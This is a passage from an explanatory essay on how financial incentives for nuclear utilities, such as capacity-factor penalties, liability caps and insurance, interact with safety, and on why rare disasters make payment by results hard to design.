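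An NRC paper from the 1980s counted eleven states with incentive plans for running reactors efficiently. Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators* (1991), a survey for the NRC, found 21 plans covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven of the plans used a formula fixed in advance, and most of the others left the payment to the state commission's judgment.

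New Jersey's formula, which began in 1987, had a benchmark of 70 percent and a dead band from 60 to 80. Below 60 percent, the utility paid 20 percent of the cost of replacement power, and below 50 it paid 25 percent. Above 80 percent, it kept similar shares of the savings. The state reviewed each case below 40 percent individually.

Public Service Electric and Gas, which owned shares in five reactors, had a combined capacity factor of 54.8 percent in 1987 and paid a penalty of $19.6 million. Its shortfall from the 70 percent benchmark was 15.2 points. If the penalty was 20 percent of the cost of replacement power, each missing point cost about $6.4 million. The table applies that cost to other capacity factors, under the 1987 rules and the 1990 rules that replaced them.

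| Capacity factor | Penalty, 1987 rules | Penalty, 1990 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 64% | 0 | $1.9 million |
| 60% | 0 | $9.7 million |
| 59% | $14.2 million | $11.6 million |
| 54.8% | $19.6 million | $19.9 million |
| 49% | $33.8 million | $34.8 million |

(The company actually paid $22.5 million for 49.0 percent in 1988, presumably because replacement power was cheaper that year.)

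Under New Jersey's 1987 rules, falling from 60 to 59 percent cost a utility $14.2 million. The utility paid nothing inside the dead band, but once its result fell below the band, it paid for the whole distance from 70 percent. The 1990 rules removed this jump by measuring the shortfall only from the band's lower edge, which they raised to 65 percent. They also charged higher rates. Falling from 60 to 59 percent then cost $1.9 million, while a year as bad as 1987 cost about as much as before.

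### Good and bad schemes

The NRC doesn't set electricity rates, and states don't regulate reactor safety, so the Commission mostly offered advice. In May 1991 the staff sent the commissioners its final version, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives*, with few changes from the draft.

The Commission thought a good scheme rewards lasting reliability. A utility that properly fixes a recurring pump fault gets more output and avoids sudden shutdowns, which test the operators and safety systems and have a small chance of leading to something more serious. To meet a target under a bad scheme, a utility might be tempted to keep running a reactor with safety problems or restart one before it is ready. The Commission feared that utilities might "hurry work, take short cuts, or delay a shutdown for maintenance".

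Over several years, safety and output mostly require the same maintenance. They conflict when a utility has to decide whether to stop the reactor this week or next month, and depending on how the incentive scheme is designed, that decision can be worth a lot of money.

### A repair in December

The NRC was especially concerned about sharp thresholds, where a utility that narrowly misses a target must pay much or all of the replacement cost.

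Suppose a single 1,000-megawatt reactor operates under New Jersey's 1987 rules, and replacement power costs an extra $20 per megawatt-hour. By the morning of December 17, the reactor has produced 4.956 million megawatt-hours, 59 percent of its maximum output to that point. Engineers then find a leaking valve. Replacing it would require a week-long shutdown, but the reactor's license doesn't require them to replace it immediately.

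If the utility repairs the valve now, the reactor runs for 8 of the last 15 days and ends the year at 58.8 percent, 11.2 points below the benchmark. Each point is 87,600 megawatt-hours, which cost $1.75 million to replace. The utility pays 20 percent of the total replacement cost, or $3.9 million. If it waits until January, the reactor finishes at 60.7 percent, within the dead band, and the utility pays nothing. The lost week then counts in the next year, where it costs the utility nothing as long as the reactor stays in the dead band.

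Waiting carries a risk, but the utility may find it cheap. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the valve fails in January and shuts the reactor for 60 days. That would take 16.4 points off the next year's capacity factor and bring a penalty of about $5.8 million, if the reactor would otherwise have reached 70 percent. A tenth of that is about $0.6 million, much less than the $3.9 million the utility saves by waiting. (The sum leaves out damage to the plant and harm to the public, for which the law limits a nuclear operator's liability.)

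If the penalty started from zero at 60 percent, waiting would save the utility only $0.4 million. If the utility paid 20 percent of the replacement cost for every lost megawatt-hour, with no dead band, the week would cost it about $670,000 in either year, so waiting would save nothing.

### Short periods and narrow dead bands

Utilities face a deadline at the end of each measuring period. Florida measured its reactors every six months, so its utilities had two a year. The Commission suggested a rolling average over three or four years, with allowance for refueling and bad weather. A lost week lowers a three-year average by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a one-year average, so it is less likely to decide whether the utility pays a penalty. If a postponed repair leads to a long breakdown, the breakdown is also more likely to fall in the same averaging period as the postponement.

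The Commission also wanted a "reasonably broad" dead band, which it called a null zone. New Jersey's experience suggests that a broad band is not enough, because the state's 1987 band was 20 points wide and the jump at its edge was still worth $14.2 million.

Arkansas's rules also created pressure, especially during short outages. From 1983, when the utility fell below its benchmark, it bore the full cost of replacement power for the first 30 days of outages in a 12-month period (not counting refueling) and 10 percent after that. Ending an outage a day sooner therefore saved it ten times as much in those first 30 days, which cover most short repairs, as it did later. The original rules had been harsher, and the utility paid $30.5 million in 1982. Pacific Northwest Laboratory reports that the utility weighed its operating decisions carefully so that the money would not obscure safety concerns,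 so its managers evidently felt the pressure, even if they resisted it.

### Money tied to the NRC's own ratings

Some regulators tried to pay for safety more directly. NRC staff rated each plant in the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP), in which lower scores were better. In 1989 Massachusetts approved a settlement that tied some of Boston Edison's revenue to the rating of its Pilgrim reactor, which had recently been out of service for 33 months:

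| Measure | Largest reward | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | $15 million | $30 million |
| Five safety and maintenance indicators | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| SALP rating | $3 million | $6 million |

Each tenth of a point on the SALP rating outside a dead band from 1.6 to 1.8 was worth $500,000. Pilgrim's 1990 rating of 1.7 fell within the band, so it brought no payment. New York had proposed a scheme based on SALP ratings and NRC fines, with cash bonuses for plant workers, but withdrew it.

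The Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy group that helped negotiate the Pilgrim settlement, defended its choice of measures. It had hired experts to find indicators that would encourage timely maintenance and give early warning of problems. This aim is reasonable because a plant's capacity factor may stay high until neglected equipment fails.

The NRC replied that its ratings were unsuitable for the purpose. They covered selected areas of a plant's work, and inspectors based them on judgment rather than measurement. The NRC wanted utilities to deal with the problems described in each report, but with money at stake, a utility might do whatever raised its score fastest instead of making the repair that did the most for safety. The maintenance backlog had the same weakness as PG&E's leak counts, because a utility could shorten it by listing fewer jobs.

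Tying money to the ratings could also make them less accurate. NRC inspectors depend on plant staff to tell them about problems that a routine inspection would miss, and the NRC tries to ensure that nobody is punished for speaking up. If a worse rating costs the company $500,000 for each tenth of a point, managers have a reason to discourage staff from talking to inspectors. The state would then be paying for a rating based on less information, and the NRC would be less able to find hazards. The same problem could arise wherever money depends on a safety assessor's findings, including tests of AI models.

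The NRC also objected that a large penalty for a barely satisfactory plant could take money away from improving it. It added that a state scheme aimed at safety might intrude on the federal government's exclusive authority over reactor safety.

The nuclear industry agreed with much of this. In its comments on the draft, NUMARC (1990), the industry's group for regulatory matters, asked for long-term measures, gradual formulas and a dead band. It also wanted the NRC to stop giving numerical SALP grades, complaining that states and financial analysts were using them to judge companies. The industry had an interest in ending grades that could make its companies look bad, but that doesn't weaken the NRC's own reasons.

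### Whether the schemes did harm

The NRC believed the effect on safety was small. Staff had reached a similar view in 1981, after the Three Mile Island accident led them to study financial pressures on safety. NRC's *Task IV.F* gives two reasons. A utility must follow its plant's technical specifications to keep its license, which limits the repairs it can postpone. It would also lose far more from a wrecked reactor and the cleanup than it could gain by taking risks. The second reason holds only if managers take a small chance of disaster seriously even when they are sure to face a penalty at the end of the year.

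Chilk (1990), the Commission's secretary, wrote in the memo *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* that the chairman thought the policy unnecessary at that time, though all the commissioners approved the draft for comment. The NRC received 37 comments, 14 of them from state utility commissions. Most of those 14 said that rational schemes did not harm safety, and many added that they used none of the features the NRC disliked. New York, for example, used a sliding scale, and North Carolina let a utility that missed its target avoid a penalty by showing that it had acted prudently. Many of the utilities that commented wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes unless someone could show that they improved safety.

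These opinions are weak evidence, because state commissions were defending their own rules and utilities disliked penalties. New Jersey utilities testified that the scheme had no measurable bad effect on safety, even though they had a reason to complain about it. But a utility that had postponed a necessary repair would have been unlikely to admit it. The NRC had not analyzed the schemes' effect on safety in detail.

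In California's scheme for Southern California Edison, the dead band began at 55 percent, measured over fuel cycles of about 18 months. Of the twelve completed cycles in the 1991 survey, five ended between 55.1 and 57.0 percent, and one ended just below the band, at 54.6. Managers could have produced this cluster by pushing reactors just past the edge, but chance could easily explain it too, since there were only twelve results and the national average in 1987 was only 58 percent. Edison didn't operate all of these reactors, and it said that it did not tailor the operation of its San Onofre plant to the target. The 54.6 percent result cost Edison only $560,000, partly because the state made allowance for the reactor having stayed on line past its planned shutdown to meet summer demand. The only other cycle below 55 percent, at 37.3, was at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona and cost Edison $5.3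 million.

Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon plant had a scheme with no threshold. Under a 28-year settlement from 1988, the company earned a set price for each unit of electricity the plant produced and carried the risk of breakdowns and long outages. The company said that preventive maintenance had since become a high priority, and that operating and maintenance budgets had risen by 20 to 25 percent. The NRC hoped a long-term scheme would have this effect, but this account comes from the company, which liked the arrangement.

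### What happened to spending

The NRC later paid for a statistical study of whether incentive schemes changed what utilities spent on running and maintaining their reactors. *An Analysis of the Impacts of Economic Incentive Programs* (Kavanaugh and Monroe, 1996) used data on American plants from 1986 to 1990 and controlled for each plant's age and size, its owner's finances, the cost of replacement power and NRC fines. The schemes were associated with about $1.32 million more in annual spending per plant, just over 1 percent of the average. Financially weaker companies responded more strongly.

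The result gives no sign that utilities under these schemes cut maintenance overall, but it is fragile. The estimated effect of having a scheme was $3.4 million, $16.7 million or $45 million a year, depending on the version of the model, and the researchers trusted the smallest estimate. When they analyzed each year separately, several of the effects changed direction. Penalties also outweighed rewards during those years, so the study can't show how utilities would behave if they were mostly earning rewards.

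Higher spending does not necessarily make a plant safer. A utility might hire extra crews to finish a refueling outage sooner, which would raise its spending and output but leave less time for checks. The researchers left the link between spending and safety to later work. Annual spending figures also would not show whether a utility had moved a repair from December to January.

### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

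The deregulation of electricity markets gave nuclear plants a much stronger incentive to produce. Regulated utilities, most of which owned only one or two reactors, ran the American nuclear industry for its first four decades (Davis and Wolfram, 2011, *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*). From the late 1990s, utilities sold almost half of the country's reactors to independent companies that sell power at market prices. Those companies keep the full value of each extra megawatt-hour, compared with the 20 or 25 percent share in New Jersey's first scheme. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

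Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years. In an invented example, if safety incidents fell from 4 to 2 a year at sold reactors and from 4 to 3 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be one fewer incident a year. The comparison removes industry-wide improvements, such as those due to new NRC rules.

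Hausman found that output rose after the sales and that safety improved on several measures. In a shorter article on the research, she said more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved. Her explanation is that managers selling into a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. An owner paid for output loses money when a fault shuts the reactor.

Other changes could account for part of the improvement. The sales brought new managers as well as new incentives, and some companies acquired many reactors and could apply what they learned at one to the rest. The method also assumes that, without the sales, the sold reactors would have followed the same trend as the unsold ones, which is hard to verify.

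A larger limitation is that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, so a study of the sales has to rely on lesser events and other indirect measures. These measures are useful if the same bad practices cause both small incidents and disasters. But they would not reveal a problem if an owner prevented the frequent faults that interrupt output and neglected a backup system that the plant might need once in a century.

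Hausman's result is still the best evidence here that a strong incentive to produce need not make reactors less safe in ordinary operation. It is compatible with the NRC's warnings because an owner selling at market prices has no annual target to reach. In the December example, the owner would lose a week's sales whether it repaired the valve in December or January, so it would have a reason to wait only if power prices were about to fall.

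### The policy since 1991

It is unclear whether the 1991 statement is still formally in force. The NRC was still tracking state schemes in 1995, when Pacific Northwest Laboratory's *Incentive regulation of investor-owned nuclear power plants by public utility regulators* updated the earlier surveys because such schemes could harm safety. Parts of the statement no longer apply, because the NRC stopped issuing SALP ratings in the late 1990s and state commissions no longer set the revenue of most of the reactors that utilities sold. These changes don't affect the advice on thresholds, measuring periods and dead bands, and a state that still pays a utility by capacity factor has the same reasons to follow it.

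## Why rare disasters defeat payment by results

No American reactor has melted down since 1979, so a regulator can learn little from the meltdown record about which reactors are dangerous. Payment by results works only if a careful company's results differ from a careless company's, and soon enough for the regulator to act. Power cuts meet this condition within a year or so because a network has thousands of them, but disasters are too rare to meet it.

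### What a clean record proves

Suppose one company has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 2 percent chance. The safer company has a 95 percent chance of getting through a five-year price control without a disaster (0.99⁵), and the riskier one has a 90 percent chance (0.98⁵). If a regulator initially thinks a company is equally likely to be either, five years without a disaster raise its confidence that the company is the safer one from 50 to 51 percent. The regulator would need about 290 such years to be 95 percent confident.

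A disaster is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. It is twice as likely at the riskier company, so after a disaster the regulator should think there is a 67 percent chance that it is dealing with the riskier company. The penalty would fall on the safer company a third of the time.

Under the statistical rule of three, the highest yearly failure rate reasonably compatible with n years without a failure is about 3/n. This is the rate p at which n clean years would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3. Thirty clean years therefore rule out only yearly rates above about 10 percent, and ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 clean years.

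Pooling many companies gives a longer record. A hundred reactors running for 20 years without a meltdown would rule out average rates above 0.15 percent per reactor per year. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), a study of nuclear insurance, cites an official estimate of 0.005 percent from 1975, a later one of 0.03 percent, and studies of particular plants that ranged from 0.0002 to 0.1 percent. Those 2,000 reactor-years without a meltdown would be compatible with all of these estimates. The pooled record also gives only an average, so it can't identify a badly run plant.

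### Injury rates and deaths

A regulator could instead count more common events, such as injuries. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) tested the usual measure, the rate of recordable injuries, using 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies, some of which build power infrastructure.

If injuries strike at random, a company's measured injury rate (injuries per 200,000 hours worked) can be far from its true long-run rate. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 5.66. A company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours (a rate of 1.4) can't be statistically distinguished from one with 24 in 6 million hours (0.8). Measuring a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05 either way takes about 300 million hours, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

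Hallowell and colleagues used each company's past injury rates to predict its later ones. Between 96 and 98 percent of the variation was random, and a company needed more than 100 months of data before its record predicted much. They conclude that companies that base performance reviews on the rate are probably rewarding luck. They also found no association between injury rates and deaths, which contradicts the strong version of Heinrich's triangle, in which minor and fatal accidents occur in fixed proportions and share the same causes.

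Random variation in injury rates matters less for a large utility. By the study's figures, a company with a rate of 3.0 over 20 million hours can place its true rate between about 2.7 and 3.4, so it would notice if injuries doubled. The study's failure to find a link between injury rates and deaths is more troubling, because more hours of data don't help if sprains and electrocutions have different causes. The ten companies probably had few deaths, though, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship. Even so, a regulator has no good reason to assume that paying for fewer sprains will also prevent deaths.

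### How large the penalty must be

A regulator could ignore the ordinary years and impose a very large penalty after a disaster. Say a company saves c a year by cutting safety work, and the cut raises the yearly chance of a disaster by Δ. A penalty P then costs the company an extra ΔP a year on average. The cut pays unless ΔP is greater than c, so the penalty has to satisfy

P > c/Δ

If the company saves £50 million a year and adds one chance in a thousand of a disaster, the penalty must exceed £50 billion. The required penalty grows quickly as the added risk gets smaller:

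| Increase in the yearly chance of a disaster | Penalty needed to deter a £50 million saving |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | £500 million |
| 0.01 | £5 billion |
| 0.001 | £50 billion |
| 0.0001 | £500 billion |

Utility schemes work on a much smaller scale. The largest safety penalty Southern California Edison faced was $5 million a year. If a cost cut added a one-in-a-thousand chance of incurring that penalty, the expected penalty would outweigh a saving of at most $5,000 a year.

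Rewards cost even more. Noe and Young (2012), in *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, compare a scientist with a bank's risk manager. The scientist has a 1 percent chance of making a valuable invention, but only by working hard, at a personal cost equivalent to £10,000. A £1 million bonus for the invention is just enough, and because the firm pays it only one time in a hundred, the average cost is £10,000. The risk manager can eliminate a 1 percent risk of disaster at the same personal cost. The bonus for avoiding collapse must also be £1 million, because a lazy manager would earn it 99 percent of the time anyway. But a diligent manager always avoids collapse, so the bank pays the bonus every year. By the same arithmetic, a regulator that relied on rewards would have to pay the company in the earlier example £50 billion for every clean year.

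Fear of ruin reduces these sums. Noe and Young estimate that a manager with a typical dislike of risk would need about £330,000, still 33 times the cost of the effort.

Spending £50 million a year to remove one chance in a thousand of a disaster is worthwhile only if the disaster would do more than £50 billion of harm. If it would do £10 billion, society is better off saving the money, and no penalty is needed. If it would do more than £50 billion, a company that had to pay for all the harm would choose to do the safety work, even if the regulator did not know how much the work reduced the risk (Δ). This is the economic case for liability, and it depends on the company being able to pay.

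### Companies that cannot pay

Few companies could pay £50 billion. A company worth £5 billion can lose only £5 billion, so a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of disaster costs it an average of £5 million a year. If cutting safety adds that risk but saves £50 million a year, the company gains by cutting. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because it can lose only the $100 million.

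In his model, an injurer that must pay for any harm it causes (strict liability) takes no care if its assets are small enough, and takes more care as its assets grow. Under a negligence rule, which makes the injurer pay only if it failed to take proper care, a company can behave well with fewer assets. Suppose the yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 percent with proper care and 0.2 percent without. Under strict liability, cutting safety adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of losing everything. Under negligence, it adds the full 0.2 points, because a careful company pays nothing. The assets needed to deter the £50 million cut therefore fall from £50 billion to £25 billion.

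That is still far more than most utilities have. A court must also be able to determine what proper care was. And a company that takes proper care no longer pays for the harm it causes, so it may run plants that aren't worth the risk.

The law sometimes caps a company's liability below what the company could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to protect the public and encourage nuclear power. In 1987, according to Dubin and Rothwell, each plant had $160 million of private insurance. If claims went higher, the owners of all the roughly 100 reactors would pay up to $5 million per reactor, for another $500 million. Above $660 million, the plant's owner, builders and suppliers owed the public nothing. Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988. By 2002, according to a Cato Institute article, the two layers were $200 million and about $88 million for each of 103 reactors,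 or roughly $9.3 billion in total.

Under the 1987 rules, a utility that wrecked its reactor paid the same $5 million as a utility on the other side of the country, so its main financial reason to avoid an accident was its own loss. After Three Mile Island, that loss was larger than the harm to the public. The cleanup alone was expected to cost $1 billion, and state regulators took the plant out of the rate base.

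Dubin and Rothwell's assumptions can be put into the c/Δ formula. After Three Mile Island, the NRC told utilities to install better control-room displays, emergency procedures and response centers, but set no deadlines. Dubin and Rothwell assume that these improvements would cut the yearly chance of an accident by a tenth, from 0.03 to 0.027 percent, and cost the first utilities $17 million. At their 3 percent interest rate, that is about $0.5 million a year. Dividing it by 0.00003, the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, gives a required loss of about $17 billion. They assume an accident would cost the company itself $100 million a year, which has a present value of about $3.3 billion even if it continues forever.

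Fear of an accident would not have been enough to make the utility install the equipment. But the calculation also assumes that state regulators would let the utility add 90 percent of the cost to its rate base. The company then bears only $1.7 million, and the accident loss needed to justify the equipment falls to about $1.7 billion, which is less than the company would lose. By this rough estimate, the utility installs the equipment mainly because customers pay for it, so cost-of-service regulation is working as a safety policy.

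Researchers dispute how much the liability cap was worth to reactor owners. *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) replied that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the value by a factor of four to ten, which would make it $6 million to $15 million. Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, argues in *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* that the shared pool gives victims more than they could collect from one bankrupt utility. Earth Track, which campaigns against energy subsidies, points out that even the lowest official estimate of the Fukushima cleanup cost is more than 15 times the largest American pool. Both can be right, since the pool can provide more than a single company's assets would and still be much too small.

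There is less evidence on whether the cap made owners careless. Horst noted in *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (2006) that few academic papers had tried to measure the cap's effect on operators' behavior.

### Work that nobody pays for

Payment by results can also make disasters more likely by drawing effort away from preventing them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity or clear writing, which the test doesn't measure.

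Suppose a utility has 100 engineers who can either repair ordinary faults or inspect backup equipment that may be needed once in 50 years. With no incentive payments, the company can assign 60 to repairs and 40 to inspections, and has no reason to change the split. If the regulator starts paying for each minute of interruption avoided, the company earns money by moving engineers to repairs and nothing by keeping them on inspections. In the simplest version of the model, where the two kinds of work are equally tiring, any reward for the measured task moves all the effort to it. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage. This is true even when the worker doesn't mind risk, although weak incentives had usually been explained by workers' dislike of risk.

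The result assumes that workers will do a reasonable amount without a bonus and that the two tasks compete for their time. If doing one task makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task helps both. Nuclear maintenance seems to be partly like this, since a well-kept reactor both runs more and has fewer faults. That may be why Hausman found no decline in safety after utilities sold reactors to profit-seeking owners. Rewarding output is much less likely to improve the maintenance of a backup system that never affects output.

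A regulated company also isn't on a fixed wage to begin with. Under a revenue cap, its best-measured task is spending less, and it keeps the saving. The regulator can weaken that incentive directly by letting the company keep a smaller share, which reduces c in the formula:

| Company's share of savings | What it gains from a £50 million cut | Penalty needed if Δ is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £50 million | £50 billion |
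| 25% | £12.5 million | £12.5 billion |
| 5% | £2.5 million | £2.5 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ofgem's price control deliverables fit the last row of this table, since the company must return the money for a job it doesn't do. As with full reimbursement, the company has no reason to find a cheaper way to do the job. It also has no financial reason to do the job well, so somebody has to check the work.

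Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest separating the jobs. One group does the work that is easy to measure and earns bonuses for it, and another does the rest on fixed pay. A utility could put its inspectors in a unit that has no share in the reliability payments. That would protect the inspectors' time, but not the unit's budget.

### Bonuses for hidden risk

Finance has a cruder version of the problem, in which the manager gets paid for taking the risk. *Hedge Fund Wizards* (Foster and Young 2007) describes a fictional manager named Oz, who has no investment skill but raises $100 million. He picks an unlikely event, such as a severe hurricane in Florida, to which the market gives a 10 percent chance. He sells options that oblige him to pay $110 million if it happens, and collects $11 million for them. He puts $110 million into safe government bonds paying 4 percent, which is enough to cover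 the options, and keeps $1 million to rent computers and hire staff for show.

In nine years out of ten, the event doesn't happen. The fund earns $15.4 million before fees, which is $11.4 million more than the 4 percent benchmark. Oz, the fund's manager, takes a 2 percent management fee and 20 percent of the excess, and nets over $3 million. He has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without the event. If it does happen, the investors lose nearly everything and Oz loses his job.

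A utility that stops inspecting old lines saves money steadily in exchange for a small chance of a very large loss, most of which falls on other people. Its managers need not be dishonest. Noe and Young point out that a fund manager may sincerely believe in a strategy of this kind, and a utility executive may surely be just as sincere in thinking the old inspection schedule was excessive.

Investors can't easily tell Oz from a good manager by waiting. In Noe and Young's calculation, a manager with no talent can beat the market by 8 percent a year while running about a 7 percent chance of ruin each year. An investor who starts out undecided would need about 38 years of good returns to be 95 percent sure that the manager was talented. Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, proved more generally that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers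 using their returns alone.

Some evidence suggests that real funds earn money this way. *Tail risk and hedge fund returns* (2012) reports that funds that lose value when the danger of extreme losses rises earned, on average, over 6 percent a year more than funds protected against it. This is consistent with funds being paid to sell disaster insurance. But selling insurance is legitimate if the investors know about it, and the return figure can't show how many knew.

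### Near misses and other precursors

The most common reply is to measure events that are more frequent than disasters but have the same causes. The obvious candidate is the near miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Suppose each company has 100 near misses for every disaster. A company with a 1 percent yearly risk of disaster would then have about 5 near misses in five years, and one with a 2 percent risk would have about 10. If the regulator treats any company with seven or fewer as the safer kind, it will classify the safer company correctly about 87 percent of the time and the riskier one about 78 percent of the time. This is much more accurate than counting disasters.

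Penalising near misses instead of disasters also allows a smaller penalty. If a safety cut that saves £50 million adds 0.001 to the yearly chance of disaster and 0.1 near misses a year, deterring it takes a penalty of £500 million per near miss, compared with £50 billion per disaster. But £500 million also gives companies a strong reason not to report near misses. If the riskier company reports only half of its near misses, its record looks the same as the safer company's. Edison's workers hid injuries for far less money, and near misses are easier to hide because no one is hurt.

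Paying by near misses also works only if they have the same causes as the disaster and occur in a roughly constant ratio to it. Hallowell and colleagues' result on injuries and deaths is a reason not to assume this. They objected to injury rates partly because these count a cut finger with four stitches the same as a death and leave out near misses that could have killed someone. A regulator would do better to count events in which some of the defenses against a particular disaster have already failed, such as a backup pump not working when it was needed.

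Nuclear insurers did tie some money to events of this kind. In the 1980s, a plant's private premium depended partly on an engineering rating that included radiation exposure, regulatory performance, containment and "significant events". According to Dubin and Rothwell, the average premium was about $800,000 a year, and a plant's safety performance could reduce it by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent. The difference between the best and worst plants was about $400,000 a year, and utilities could usually pass premiums on to customers. This gave plants little reason to hide events or to prevent them.

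A regulator could also collect near-miss reports without tying payments to the number of reports, and use them to decide where to send inspectors. This makes the reports more reliable, but it is no longer payment by results.

### Checking the work

Armies face a similar problem, and American military law, as Noe and Young note, punishes a sentry for sleeping on duty whether or not the enemy attacks that night. A regulator can likewise use a process measure, such as a record of completed inspections, instead of waiting for results.

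A much smaller fine is enough if the regulator penalises skipped safety work instead of disasters. If an inspector has an even chance of catching a company that cut £50 million of safety work, a fine of a little over £100 million will deter it, and a large utility could pay that. The size of the fine needed now depends on the chance of being caught, which the regulator can raise by hiring inspectors, rather than on the tiny change in the chance of a disaster.

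Judging a company by the precautions it takes works only if the regulator knows which ones prevent disasters. Shavell treats the need for this knowledge as the main limit on safety regulation. He adds that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it may cause, so it may do too much of a dangerous activity. The regulator must also be able to check that the company is taking the precautions. It is easy to see whether a sentry is awake, but Noe and Young argue that it is very hard to tell whether a risk analyst is looking for threats or just going through the motions.

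Protection against physical hazards is easier to measure without waiting for accidents. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose checking whether workers have proper protection against hazards with enough energy to kill them, instead of counting injuries. An inspector can repeat this check at any site on any day, so even a company with no accidents produces plenty of data.

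### Deferred pay

Holding back an executive's bonus for several years makes sense if the damage appears within those years. Damage from skipped tree trimming often does, but damage from rarer failures usually doesn't. In Noe and Young's example, a trader with a 5 percent yearly chance of ruin has a 77 percent chance of avoiding it for five years. The trader would then collect 5 percent of the fund in total if paid each year, or 5.6 percent if paid at the end, because the gains have compounded.

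For the utility, the effect is smaller still. If a cut adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster each year, an executive with £1 million held back for five years faces an extra expected loss of about £5,000. Some banks proposed paying bonuses in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble, but investors demand higher interest on these bonds when the risk is greater, so the bonuses would grow with the risk the bankers took.

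Foster and Young conclude that neither delaying fund managers' bonuses nor clawing them back will work unless outsiders can see what positions the managers hold. The equivalent for a utility is inspecting its power lines and the trees near them, and a regulator that can do this could fine the company directly.

### Insurance and shared liability

Insurance can turn a rare penalty into a yearly premium. Suppose a disaster would cost £100 billion and the law requires full cover. If a £50 million cut in safety work raises the yearly chance of disaster by 0.001, it adds £100 million to the expected yearly loss. If the insurer raises the premium by that much, the cut costs the company more than it saves, and the company never needs £50 billion of its own to pay a penalty.

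A judgment-proof company, one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause, won't buy liability insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might do $100,000 of harm, so seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Making insurance compulsory solves that problem, but it works well only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise the premium stays the same whatever the company does, and compulsory insurance makes things worse. For example, a utility worth $200 million with a $1 billion policy might drop inspections that it would have paid for when its own $200 million was at risk. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same conclusion.

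Insurers work from the same short accident record as regulators. Dubin and Rothwell calculated that private nuclear premiums in the 1980s implied about a 0.9 percent yearly chance of a serious accident, thirty times the NRC's estimate. Either the insurance was very expensive to run or the insurers thought reactors were far more dangerous than the NRC did, and there had been too few accidents to settle which. An insurer of AI developers would have even less data.

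Another option is to make someone else pay, as when a court holds a parent company responsible for its subsidiary. Shavell says this reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the company does. Requiring a minimum level of assets is simpler but excludes too many companies, including a chemical firm that could easily afford its expected losses of $100,000 a year but not a rare accident costing millions. Prison deters managers who have nothing to lose financially, but it is costly, and a prosecutor must prove what they neglected.

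The Price-Anderson pool and the fund California later created for wildfire claims are both forms of shared liability. A pool gives each member a reason to watch the others, but equal payments give no member a reason to be safer than average. In Dubin and Rothwell's model, a utility facing the 1987 payment of up to $5 million waits 3.8 years to install the new safety equipment, and a 30 percent discount for installing it shortens the wait by only about two months. With a $65 million payment, the same discount cuts the wait from 3.6 years to 1.7. The model uses assumed accident rates. Somebody would have to decide which reactors deserved the discount.

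Nuclear utilities also shared a risk that did not come from any law. After Three Mile Island, they feared that one more accident could close every plant in the country. "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee," the head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, credit it with much of the industry's later improvement, and contrast it with banking, where firms had no such reason to restrain one another before the 2008 crisis. Governments can't close all the banks, but they can close all the nuclear plants because there are other ways to make electricity.

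They cite the absence of any major American accident since Three Mile Island, which is weak evidence by the rule of three. The average capacity factor rose steadily from under 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. This is better evidence that the plants were well run day to day, though other changes in the industry also contributed to the rise.

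## Wildfires: pay and liability protection tied to safety

In 2019 California passed AB 1054, which combined deferred pay, a shared liability fund and checks on safety work. The state's three largest investor-owned electric companies, PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E), pay into the fund, which covers wildfire damage caused by their equipment. A company that documents a list of safety steps, including linking executives' pay to safety, receives a certificate that gives it better terms if its equipment starts a fire.

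### Why California changed the rules

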